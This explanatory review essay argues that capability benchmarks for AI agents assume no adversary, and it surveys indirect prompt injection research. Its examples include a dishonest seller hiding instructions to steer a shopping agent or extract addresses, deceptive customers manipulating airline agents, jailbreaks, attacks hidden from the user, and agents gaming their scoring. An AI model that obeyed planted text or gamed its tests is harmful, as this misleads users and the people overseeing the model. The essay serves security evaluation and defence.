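# Why Capability Research on Autonomous AI Agents Tends to Omit Adversaries

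## What does it mean for agent research to leave out the adversary?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Agents repair software, fill in forms, sort email and buy things. Researchers compare them with capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule, that measure how often an agent completes what a user asked for. An adversary is a person or program that deliberately shapes what the agent reads or uses in order to make it fail or serve another goal. Many benchmarks include no adversary, so their scores measure how an agent performs when nobody who supplies its pages, files and messages is trying to mislead it.

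### How a stranger's text reaches the agent

In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had collected 211 definitions of the word, settled on a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. For example, a user might ask an agent to find the cheapest offer for a particular phone among four online shops. The software around the model offers it a few tools, such as opening a page, clicking a button or typing into a search box. The model writes a request to open the first shop. The software carries out the request and adds the text of the page to everything the model has received so far. The model processes the longer text and writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model gives an answer or runs out of steps.

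Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, put this loop into symbols. Call the user's task x, the agent's observation at step t (a page's text, say, or a screenshot) oₜ, and its action aₜ. By step t the agent has the history

hₜ = {x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ}

and its next action depends on all of it: aₜ = A(hₜ). The user wrote x. Shopkeepers, advertisers and customers who left reviews wrote the text inside the observations. Both kinds of text sit in one history, and the agent has no reliable means of treating the user's words as instructions and the shopkeeper's as mere data. Anyone who can write on a page that the agent will open can therefore try to give it orders.

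People first noticed this in simpler systems. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a passage, followed an instruction inside the passage instead. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the trick by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers at the time were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, so the obvious attacker was the user. Five months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker needs no access to the system. The attacker can plant text on a web page, in an email or in a code repository and wait for somebody else's model to retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection, in which the user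 is the victim, and demonstrated it against Bing's chat service, among other systems.

Programmers can fix SQL injection by passing the customer's entry through a separate channel that the database never executes. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, then added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model only takes in a run of text and predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Developers can mark off the page's text or train the model to rank the user's words above it. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but the model still has no separate channel for the page's text.

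### Scoring the phone search, with and without a dishonest seller

The phone search comes from *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 91 tasks set in four simulated shops with 4,421 offers drawn from a crawl of real shops. One task is to find the cheapest offer for a Samsung Galaxy S24 Plus. An agent gets up to 50 steps and submits the web addresses of the offers it has chosen. The task counts as complete only if those addresses exactly match the benchmark's set of correct addresses, G, though separate measures of precision and recall give credit for partial answers. On the tasks that ask for the cheapest product, the best agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, completed 63 percent.

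The benchmark is difficult because product descriptions run from 15 characters to more than 14,000, and each shop has its own menus and categories. Peeters and colleagues recommend it for assessing robustness, by which they mean robustness to this kind of variation. The sellers presumably wrote their descriptions for human shoppers and search engines, and the researchers filtered the offers and chose among them by hand. Nobody in the four shops stands to gain from the agent's mistakes, and the paper mentions no attacker.

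Suppose the phone costs 699 euros in one shop and 749 in another, and the more expensive seller can edit its own product description. The seller might add a passage, perhaps invisible to human visitors, that tells shopping agents to report the 749-euro offer. If this works, the agent returns the wrong offer, fails the task, and gets the same score as if it had misread a price. The seller might instead use the passage to extract the shopper's home address without interfering with the price comparison. The agent then returns the right offer, and the benchmark records a success.

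The seller could also deceive the agent with a false price, listing the phone at 649 euros and adding the difference at checkout. The page would then contain no instruction to the agent. Because this kind of test bases the correct answer on the listed prices, an agent that believes the false price gets full marks. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this sort of attack, in which the adversary alters what a search or lookup tool returns so that the agent draws the wrong conclusions.

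Adding the seller to the test requires a second measurement. Wang and colleagues took the online shop from WebArena, an older capability benchmark, and placed hostile text in product reviews, ratings and seller-provided details. For each run they recorded whether the agent's actions achieved the attacker's goal and, separately, whether the user's task suffered. The attacks succeeded in 42 to 69 percent of runs, depending on the agent and model, and the agent often still completed the user's task. A completion rate alone would miss those cases.

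### The benign-input assumption

To compare the two tests, let s(x, W) be the score an agent earns on task x in test world W, and let C(W) be the set of worlds that an attacker could turn W into.

Capability benchmark: the average over tasks of s(x, W)

Test with an attacker: the average over tasks of the lowest s(x, W′), for W′ in C(W)

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, gave the corresponding formula for classifiers, programs that sort images or files into classes. The benign-input assumption is the premise, often unstated, that nobody wrote anything the agent reads in order to mislead it. In these terms it says that C(W) has a single member, W itself, and the two lines then give the same number. Once the seller can edit a description, C(W) contains a world for every description the seller could write, and a high average puts no floor under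 the minimum. (The score s also has to register harm as well as task completion, or the stolen address drops out of sight again.)

More ordinary testing is not enough to measure a system's worst-case performance. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure. An attacker does not pick inputs at random. Worst-case performance is also much harder to measure than average performance. A few hundred samples are usually enough to estimate the average, but finding the minimum takes a search, and a weak search makes the system look better than it is.

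Benchmark worlds tend to lack clutter as well as attackers. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) observes that they generally contain only the records a task needs, and that even the benchmarks that execute real tool calls give the agent a cooperative world.

### A threat model for the seller

"Assume an attacker" is too vague to test, because a critic can always imagine one who rewrites the model's weights, and no agent could withstand that. Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model that sets out the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning under nearly the same headings. For an agent, it also helps to specify who the attacker is and what needs protecting. The seller's threat model might read as follows.

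| Part | In the phone search |
|---|---|
| Who attacks | A seller in one of the four shops |
| Goal | To have the agent report or buy the seller's phone although a cheaper one exists |
| Knowledge | Agents visit the shop, and the seller can rehearse on publicly available ones; the seller does not see the user's instruction |
| Can change | The seller's own titles, descriptions, prices and pictures |
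| Cannot change | Other sellers' pages, the shop's software, the user's instruction, the agent |
| Needs protecting | A true answer for the user, the user's address and payment details, an agent that finishes its work |

Each row affects how to interpret a result. Wang and colleagues bar their attacker from changing the agent's built-in instructions or inserting new elements into a page. They argue that no real seller or reviewer can do either, and that a test allowing it would exaggerate the danger. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) models a merchant who controls only the picture of its own product. To compute the doctored picture, though, the merchant also needs to know the layout of the screen the agent will see, and the paper concedes that this makes its attacker stronger than an ordinary merchant uploading a photo. Because the paper states this assumption, readers can discount the results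 accordingly. A threat model can also be short, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) needs only three sentences to give one for a program that summarises product reviews.

The row on goals is awkward because sellers have always tried to influence buyers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, businesses could put six kinds of manipulation into their descriptions, from familiar sales psychology to prompt injection. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a second AI model rewrites a product description so that buying agents will favour it, but is told not to invent features. The seller is deliberately shaping what the agent reads, but the shopper may still get a good product. One could defensibly draw the line at false statements and commands addressed to the agent, though a seller who learns which phrases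 agents favour could still take sales from a better offer without crossing it.

### Other hostile parties

The seller is the standard attacker in indirect prompt injection, a third party who writes content the agent reads. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from direct injection, where the attacker is the user. For example, a shopper might talk a shop's assistant into revealing internal data, in which case the victim is the company that runs the assistant.

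Tool suppliers can be hostile too. If the agent uses an outside price-lookup service, whoever runs it can return doctored prices. Zhan and colleagues call this position "Man-in-the-Tool" and add that a supplier can write an enticing description of a tool to get agents to choose it. They judge the danger highest where agents find third-party tools by their descriptions, and lower in closed deployments.

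The last possible adversary is another agent. An agent that negotiates for the seller has the seller's motives, and an attack may already have compromised an honest agent. Chhabra and colleagues describe injected instructions that pass from agent to agent over channels the agents trust. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) lists stored memory as a route for outside content, along with web pages, tool outputs and tool descriptions. Memory can also delay an attack. An instruction that the agent saves during Monday's phone search can take effect on Thursday, when the page it came from is no longer open.

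### Neighbouring gaps

Benchmarks can have other gaps that people easily confuse with a missing adversary, such as leaving out accidents. Greshake and colleagues note that Bing's chatbot produced unsettling output soon after its launch, and that search chatbots cited one another's errors, all without anyone attacking them. In the phone search, an outdated price would be enough to mislead the agent. Researchers can add such accidents to a benchmark at random and still learn little about the seller, who will look for whatever works.

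Harmful requests are also a separate matter. If a user asks the agent to post fake reviews of a rival's phone, nobody is deceiving the agent, and a test has to establish whether it refuses. *Mind the Web* (2025) distinguishes an earlier study, in which users gave agents harmful instructions, from its own experiments, in which a well-meaning user sends the agent to a malicious page. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) excludes misuse by humans because another literature covers it.

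An agent can also game its own scoring, for instance by finding the file of correct answers. This cheats the researcher and involves no outsider. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) warns that the benchmarks for agents in security work "are not yet secure" themselves. But even if researchers repaired every such hole, all the sellers in the four shops would still be honest.

### The claim

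Zhan and colleagues say that current evaluations test whether an agent can use its tools correctly, but never what happens when the tools return false information. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) is more cautious. Discussing the well-known benchmarks AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench and WebShop, it says that many of them primarily measure task completion and "do not always" test resistance to adversarial pressure. Neither claim is based on a count of papers. Both papers also introduce their own adversarial tests, so both teams have a reason to find the existing ones inadequate.

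The field as a whole does include research on adversaries. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) synthesises 247 papers on agent security. Benchmarks such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024, combine a user's legitimate task with an attacker's objective, and AgentDojo's tasks are realistic. Security researchers therefore do measure whether agents complete their tasks.

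The claim to test is that papers whose main result is how well an agent completes tasks usually obtain that result under the benign-input assumption, often without stating it, while a separate literature studies the attackers. WebArena's shop fits this pattern, since one group built it to measure capability and another added the hostile reviews years later. The claim would be weaker if a substantial share of capability papers ran their own tasks with an attacker present. A line about prompt injection under "limitations" would not count against it, because the reported score would still come from tests without an attacker.

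## How often do agent papers and benchmarks assume benign inputs?

Nobody appears to have counted how many papers on agent capability test their agents with an attacker present. This would require choosing a set of papers, such as every agent paper at a few large conferences in one year, and checking whether each one names an adversary and whether it reports a task score under attack. Several reviews have made similar counts, but with other papers or other questions. Their figures range from 6 to 53 percent, largely because the reviewers counted different things.

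### What the 53 percent measures

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias et al., 2025) reviews 84 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that proposed or applied a method for evaluating agents. Two reviewers independently screened 138 papers from arXiv and Google Scholar to select the 84, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers then recorded which of four kinds of metric each paper used. Technical metrics, such as task success and speed, appeared in 83 percent of the papers, safety and governance metrics in 53 percent, and human-centred and economic metrics in 30 percent each.

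The 53 percent covers all agent papers coded as addressing safety and governance, and adversarial robustness is only one of eight topics in that group. The others are value alignment, error recovery, failure rates, regulatory compliance, explainability, fairness audits and a check on how much autonomy the code gives the agent. Reviewers included a paper if they answered yes to any of three yes-or-no questions, none of which mentions an attacker. A paper that counted how often a medical assistant failed on unusual cases would qualify, so the figure does not show that about half of agent papers test attackers.

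The 53 percent figure is also not a strict ceiling, because the scheme lists "robustness to noise or adversarial examples in narrow performance settings" under technical metrics. A paper could therefore test an attack without being counted in the safety group. Probably few did, which would put the true share well below 53 percent, but the published figures cannot confirm this.

Some of the subgroup figures also appear inconsistent with the overall ones. If every paper comes from either academia or industry, the overall share must lie between the shares for the two groups. For human-centred metrics, however, Meimandi and colleagues give 34 percent for academic papers, 57 percent for industry papers and 30 percent overall. Their technical figures have the same problem, with 96 and 87 percent in the subgroups and 83 percent overall. The economic figures (14, 39 and 30 percent) are possible.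 A change of denominator might explain the mismatch, since a chart in the appendix gives shares of all 138 papers as well as of the papers that qualified. The paper does not explain it, and it gives no academic and industry split for safety and governance, so readers cannot check the 53 percent figure in the same way.

The sample is also poorly suited to a census. The team looked for papers about evaluation, including industry white papers, and about one in six of the papers it kept contained no technical metric.

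### What a search for security benchmarks threw out

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) come closer to a count, more or less by accident, in another review, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, which collects benchmarks that evaluate the security or safety of tool-using agents. They searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 whose title or abstract contained the word "agent", a word such as "benchmark", and at least one of the words "safety", "security", "privacy", "confidentiality", "policy", "risk" or "attack". After automatic filtering, they inspected 301 papers by hand.

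They removed 11 papers that proposed no benchmark and 135 that did not test tool-calling agents. Of the remaining 155, they removed 52 because the benchmark did not evaluate security or safety. So even among agent benchmarks whose papers used one of the seven words, a third evaluated neither. The share among all agent benchmarks is presumably higher, since papers that test security tend to mention it in the abstract.

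The figure of a third is rough, and the share leaving out attackers is probably larger, for two reasons. "Policy" and "risk" have many uses unrelated to attackers. The review also deliberately treats security and safety together, because benchmark authors seldom say whether a rule is meant to stop an adversary or prevent an accident. One of its examples is the rule that an airline's agent must not help with a booking once the passenger has flown part of it. An agent might break that rule because a customer lied to it or because it misread a date. A benchmark can therefore pass this filter without containing an attacker.

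### Agents that do security work

Researchers who build agents for security work have more reason than most to expect hostile inputs, because their agents scan source code for vulnerabilities, sort intrusion alerts and read the logs of machines that someone may have broken into. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on such agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026. In all 100, the agent passes raw material directly to the language model, and in 55 the agent reads system logs, which an intruder can write to.

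Task success or completion is the most common measure of results, used in 51 of the 100 papers reviewed. Ten papers report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Eight report how well a defence worked, and six test whether the agent resists injected instructions. Many papers use more than one of these measures, so merging the lists that Nie and colleagues give for the three adversarial measures leaves twelve papers.

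Even twelve is too high a count, because the review includes papers that are entirely about attacks on agents. The six papers on injected instructions include the AgentDojo benchmark, RedAgent, which generates jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and a benchmark that compares attacks with defences. That leaves at most three papers that test whether planted text can misdirect an agent built for some other security job. One of them describes ZT-ICAS, a vulnerability scanner tested with manipulated code comments and dependency metadata.

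Nie and colleagues call the shortage of such tests concerning and want adversarial tests to become a default wherever an agent reads untrusted material. They also report that in 95 of the papers the agent can run without human involvement, and only 13 describe a component that enforces limits on what it may do, which makes the shortage look worse.

Some of the gap may have innocent explanations. The review counts metrics, so it can miss papers that discuss hostile inputs without measuring their effect. Some agents also have no live opponent, such as one that repairs known bugs in an archived program. People who use an agent as a security tool may focus on the attacker in their task and forget that someone might attack the tool itself, though nothing in the review shows what they were thinking. Tests against attackers are probably even rarer in ordinary agent papers than in these security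 papers, but the review does not cover ordinary agent papers.

### Agents that research the open web

Deep research agents search the web, read many pages and write a report with citations. Anyone who can publish a page has some chance of getting it into the report. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) cites five earlier surveys of search and deep research agents and notes that they cover design, optimisation and evaluation systematically but "focus only on capability". It adds that three benchmarks of research ability, GAIA, BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, include no adversary.

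The remark about the benchmarks is unusually direct, since most authors who criticize capability tests say only that the tests concentrate on task success. The remark about the surveys is weaker evidence. Surveys of capability naturally focus on capability, and we can't tell from five surveys that leave out attackers how many of the underlying papers did the same. Luo and colleagues also propose a new attack, so they have the usual reason to find existing work incomplete.

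They did count the security studies, and a search running up to September 2026 found 34 that stated a threat model or security goal for such agents and reported measurements. Only nine of the 34 dealt with the planning stage, in which the agent decides what to look up next based on what it has already read. None tried to poison a commercial product's research from beginning to end, and none considered an attacker who controls the search service or another supplier. The team excluded pure capability studies from this set, so the missing share for capability papers cannot be calculated from it either.

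### Ten well-known benchmarks

Another approach is to classify the best-known benchmarks one by one. *OS-SPEAR* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for testing agents that operate phones and computers, separates earlier benchmarks that mostly assess performance from those that assess safety and robustness. *AgentAudit* (2026) similarly separates capability from security evaluation, and counts AgentBench, one of the earliest agent benchmarks, as a capability benchmark. Chhabra and colleagues give a longer list of 13 capability benchmarks and 18 for security or safety.

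The table covers ten familiar benchmarks, each described by Luo and colleagues or in at least one of these papers. The benchmarks are not a sample, so a percentage calculated from them would be misleading. The last column relies on those later descriptions, which may be less complete than the benchmark's own paper.

| Benchmark | Who controls what the agent reads | What later authors record |
|---|---|---|
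| WebArena | The researchers, who host the websites | Assesses performance (*OS-SPEAR*) |
| VisualWebArena | The researchers, who host the websites | No safety focus (Chhabra and colleagues) |
| WebShop | The researchers, who run a simulated shop | No safety focus (Chhabra and colleagues) |
| OSWorld | The researchers, who set up the computer | Assesses performance (*OS-SPEAR*); no safety focus (Chhabra and colleagues) |
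| AndroidWorld | The researchers, who set up the phone | Assesses performance (*OS-SPEAR*); no safety focus (Chhabra and colleagues) |
| AgentBench | The researchers, across eight environments | Mainly task completion (*AgentAudit*); no safety focus (Chhabra and colleagues) |
| tau-bench | The researchers, plus a simulated customer | No safety focus (Chhabra and colleagues) |
| GAIA | Largely whoever publishes on the web | No adversary (Luo and colleagues) |
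| BrowseComp | Whoever publishes on the web | No adversary (Luo and colleagues) |
| DeepResearch Bench | Whoever publishes on the web | No adversary (Luo and colleagues) |

Only the last three rows are based on a statement about adversaries. The entries from Chhabra and colleagues are weaker evidence than they look, because the way they sorted the benchmarks nearly guarantees the result. In their table's safety focus column, all 13 capability benchmarks have a dash and all 18 security and safety benchmarks have a tick. A team could have run one experiment with an attacker, reported it near the end of its paper and still ended up in the capability group. *Risky-Bench* (2026) is also consistent with this, since it says that safety is typically a secondary constraint in capability benchmarks.

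The table leaves out six prominent tests of software or professional work: SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench, TheAgentCompany, MLE-bench, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Someone still has to check whether the original papers name an attacker or report a result under attack, so for now these benchmarks aren't evidence for or against the claim.

As the middle column suggests, how safe it is to assume benign inputs depends on where the agent runs. On a website or computer that the researchers run, nobody else can plant anything. The researchers can't guarantee this on the open web. Although they don't supply an adversary in GAIA, an agent working on one of its questions could land on a page with a hidden instruction, follow it and return a wrong answer, which the scoring would treat as an ordinary mistake.

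Tau-bench, which tests agents that serve retail and airline customers under a company's rules, is the hardest of the ten to place. Chhabra and colleagues treat it as a capability benchmark. Hong and colleagues analysed the rules of its successor, τ²-Bench, as security and safety requirements, including the rule about passengers who have already flown. In their tests, 52 percent of runs broke a requirement with GPT-4o as the underlying model, and 20 percent did with GPT-5. A customer who asks for a forbidden cancellation could be confused or could be trying to cheat the airline, and the agent fails in the same way in either case. Such a benchmark can therefore measure resistance to a crude attacker even if nobody wrote a threat model. It would not measure resistance to a third party who hid instructions in the airline's records.

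Other researchers have since reused some of these environments to study safety, as with the hostile reviews that a later paper added to WebArena's shop. OS-Harm tests agents for unsafe actions and side effects on OSWorld's desktop, and DoomArena lets testers combine attacks across several environments.

### How large the security literature is

Research on attacks against agents is now a substantial field. Ling and colleagues synthesise 247 papers, and the search by Hong and colleagues ended with 80 benchmarks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts 274 papers into applications, threats and defences. These numbers cannot be added together, because the collections have different inclusion criteria and presumably overlap. The "applications" in the survey of 274 are papers in which an agent does security work, such as probing a company's network for weaknesses.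 Many of those resemble the papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, in which few researchers attack the agent itself.

The size of this security literature also doesn't show how often capability papers omit adversaries. A few hundred papers could be a large or small part of agent research, depending on how many capability papers there are. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google Scholar listed more than twice as many papers mentioning "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. That search picks up much more than capability research, but it suggests that security researchers are trying to keep up with a field that is growing very fast.

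Some security benchmarks have the opposite gap from capability papers, in that they measure the attacker's success but not the agent's useful work. Shahriar and colleagues found that, beyond the attack success rate, the field lacks metrics that readers can compare across benchmarks. Chhabra and colleagues list 18 security and safety benchmarks, six of which have an attack success rate. Four of the six also have some measure of how well the agent did its job. The list gives no such measure for the other two, one of which is InjecAgent.

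Coverage within the security literature is also uneven. Shahriar and colleagues found many benchmarks for attacks that arrive in the user's request or a tool's response, but far fewer for attacks in messages between agents. Ling and colleagues found too little testing of long tasks and of agents that retain information over time. Many benchmarks also don't make clear what they are protecting, so a reader may be unable to tell which rule an agent broke when it failed. In the review by Hong and colleagues, 61 percent of the benchmarks gave the agent no security or safety requirements, and another 24 percent gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

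### What developers disclose

Companies that sell agents also publish test results. Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 widely used agents by 31 December 2025. They included only public, general-purpose products that could plan, act on outside systems and carry out most of a task on their own. The team used only public information, ran no tests and gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. Developers had published capability benchmark results for nine agents and had disclosed no internal safety results for 25. The team found no information about third-party testing for 23.

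According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, developers had disclosed agentic safety evaluations for four of the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The number tested against an attacker could be higher, because companies may not publish their tests. It could also be lower, because the index counts agentic safety evaluations whether or not they involve an attack such as a hostile web page.

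The count of four is slightly uncertain. In a case study of ChatGPT Agent, Staufer and colleagues write that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated system card, which is a developer's published report on the tests and known risks of a model or product. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that Codex and Claude Code also have agent-specific cards, but they do not explain the difference.

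The index also records defences against prompt injection, which developers had documented for seven of the 30 agents. Documenting a defence does not show how well it works. Perplexity, which develops the Comet browser, had published research on reducing prompt injection, yet security researchers found several such vulnerabilities in Comet during 2025. The index team found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no capability benchmark results, so there was no published score that benign inputs could have inflated.

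Nearly all of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so what those models' developers report matters well beyond their own products. Anthropic now routinely reports prompt-injection tests. Its card for Claude Opus 5 includes them, along with tests of malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported an improvement over the previous version, measured partly on a new benchmark. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported the best result so far on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 an external test of this kind.

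OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on prompt injection that covers internal tests and an external test by Gray Swan. The internal tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. They cover users who try to override the developer's instructions and third-party content that tries to redirect the agent. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored close to the maximum on them. For attacks through third-party content, the headline figure of 99.79 percent is the rate at which the model resisted the attacks, averaged per query. It doesn't measure how often an agent finished users' tasks while under attack.

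*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a separate technical report that Google DeepMind published in May 2025, describes a set of adaptive attacks, which change in response to the system under attack. Google DeepMind built them to run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. This is good evidence that the company tests with an adversary in mind, but the report is too old to show that Google publishes such results with each model it released in 2026.

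Testing a model also does not show how an agent built on it will behave. HubSpot, for example, offers an agent builder that runs on OpenAI's models. Customers choose the agent's tools and permissions, and can set it to start work when a record changes, without anyone approving its actions. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot had commissioned outside penetration testing of the product, in which testers try to break in, but had published neither the method nor the results. Customers therefore cannot tell whether anyone has tried hiding an instruction in a record that the agent reads.

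## What changes when an attacker is added to the same tasks?

Measuring an attacker's effect requires three rates: benign utility (the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it), utility under attack (the share it completes during an attack), and the attack success rate. Many studies omit at least one. The rates also become outdated quickly, and most of those from 2024 and 2025 describe models that their developers have since replaced.

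### AgentDojo and WASP

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, pairs a user's task with an attacker's, and its software checks the simulated environment after each run to see which of the two tasks the agent carried out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reused these pairs in a contest for human attackers and counted an attack only if the agent completed both tasks. For the paper's automated attacks, the agent had to complete only the attacker's task. Users are least likely to notice attacks that meet the stricter rule, because the work they asked for still gets done.

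*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an average attack success rate of about 22 percent from the original AgentDojo paper. That figure is now out of date. In October 2026, *On Task, Off Track* reported results for seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Attacks with a fixed target succeeded on the first try at most 2.2 percent of the time, counting only runs in which the agent reached the planted text.

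The same paper tried "near-target" attacks, which aim for an outcome close to the one the user wanted. Attacks aiming for an incorrect but not harmful outcome succeeded 3.4 to 16.4 percent of the time on the first try, and up to 32 percent of the time within three tries. When the outcome was harmful, the first-try success rate was at most 5.7 percent for any model. The dishonest phone seller's attack is of the first kind, since an agent that recommends the 749-euro phone is doing almost exactly what the shopper asked.

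WASP (2025) studies this question in web browsing. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes WASP's security set as 84 combinations of a user's task, an attacker's task and a form of injection, on Reddit and GitLab sites. The attacker can plant plain text or a web address but cannot alter most of the page, such as the buttons for posting comments. A separate set of 37 tasks measures benign utility. Because the two sets differ, comparing their scores does not show how much an attack reduces task completion on the same tasks.

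WASP separates partial progress towards the attacker's goal from reaching it. An agent that starts the attacker's task but isn't capable enough to finish it has not resisted the attack, and a more capable successor might finish the task.

### A customer who lies to the airline

In the airline version of tau-bench, a language model plays the customer. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) replaces that customer with CRAFT, a team of four cooperating AI agents, in the 20 of the 50 airline tasks where the customer wants something the rules forbid. One agent finds the relevant rules, another plans a deception, a third lists the facts to withhold, and the fourth carries on the conversation.

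For example, a passenger with a basic economy ticket might ask to cancel for medical reasons without mentioning the fare or a change of plans. CRAFT can read the airline's policy and say anything, but it has no access to the booking system.

The ordinary simulated customer in tau-bench, who simply asks for something forbidden, got it from an agent running on GPT-4o in 42.5 percent of runs. The CRAFT attacker got it in 70 percent. Emotional pleading worked in half of runs, and a well-known jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" worked in only 35 percent, less often than just asking. Nakash and colleagues conclude that testing with the ordinary customer makes agents look safer than they are. That is fair, though 42.5 percent is already a high failure rate for an airline's agent.

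Utility under attack means little here, because the agent should refuse all 20 tasks. An agent can still fail a task without falling for the attack. If it tries to cancel the ticket but enters the wrong booking details, it has broken the rules without giving the customer anything. The team therefore counts an attack as successful only if the agent performs the specific forbidden action. These are 2025 results on a model released in 2024, and the 70 percent figure does not measure current agents. The comparison between the two customers is more likely to hold for newer agents.

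### Hostile web pages in late 2026

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report all three numbers in *ANGLER*. They gave eight models tasks on nine imitation websites, including versions of Walmart, GitHub and Slack, first without an attack and then with one. The attacker could add text to the user's instruction, or plant pop-ups, advertisements, distractions and other content in the pages. It had 100 runs per site against each model and learned from the outcome of each run. It could not inspect the model's internals or change how the site worked. Software checked the final state of the site to see whether the user's goal had been met and whether the attacker's had.

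On average, the agents completed 61.9 percent of tasks without an attack and 44.4 percent with one, and the attacker reached its own goal in 20.4 percent of runs. An attacker that chose at random among the available attacks reached its goal in only 15.2 percent of runs, but it still cut completion to 46.4 percent, so most of the drop in completion required no learning by the attacker.

These averages mix attackers with very different powers. Attacks that added text to the user's instruction succeeded about a third of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test. For every type of page attack, GPT-6.1 Sol clicked on the planted elements in at most 5.4 percent of runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3 percent. A seller can edit a page but not the shopper's instruction, so these two models look a good deal safer against a seller than when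 judged by their overall rates of 9.7 and 15.2 percent.

They also look safer than their predecessors. *SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) planted pop-ups in sites adapted from WebArena and a related benchmark. The attacker's goal was achieved in at least 77 percent of tests on each of nine models, and in 97 percent on GPT-5. The tests differ in too many ways to measure the improvement, but a change that large is probably not due to test design alone.

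An attack can also ruin the user's work without achieving anything for the attacker. In *INFUSE* (2026), which uses 40 tasks, only 8.4 percent of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, yet its task completion fell from 75.0 to 52.6 percent. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 33.8 percent of the time, but its task completion fell less, from 77.5 to 62.6 percent. A buyer who looked only at attack success would choose Haiku, even though GPT-4o-mini's completion rate under attack was ten points higher. Haiku may have dropped tasks when it met suspicious instructions, or it may just have got confused.

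The ten-point gap also depends on the scoring method. An AI judge produced those completion figures, while executable tests put GPT-4o-mini's completion rate at only 37.5 percent before the attack and 31.7 percent after.

Korgul and colleagues found another kind of lost work in 639 of their 3,780 runs, where the agent encountered the planted text and then used up its 35 steps without finishing the task. Their attack success rate counts only clicks on the planted button or link, so running out of steps does not count as a successful attack.

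### The Gray Swan competitions

Researchers write most of the attacks in these studies or program an AI model to write them. Gray Swan, a company whose tests several developers cite, pays members of the public to write attacks. Its first big agent competition, in March and April 2025, drew almost 2,000 participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios and over 62,000 violations of the agents' policies. Every model failed on every kind of behaviour that the participants targeted. Attacks through planted data succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks by participants acting as users.

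A later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), dealt only with indirect injection. Its 41 scenarios involved agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. In each scenario, the participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, file or web page. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action to trigger. An attack usually counted only if it triggered that action and left no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user.

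The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent.

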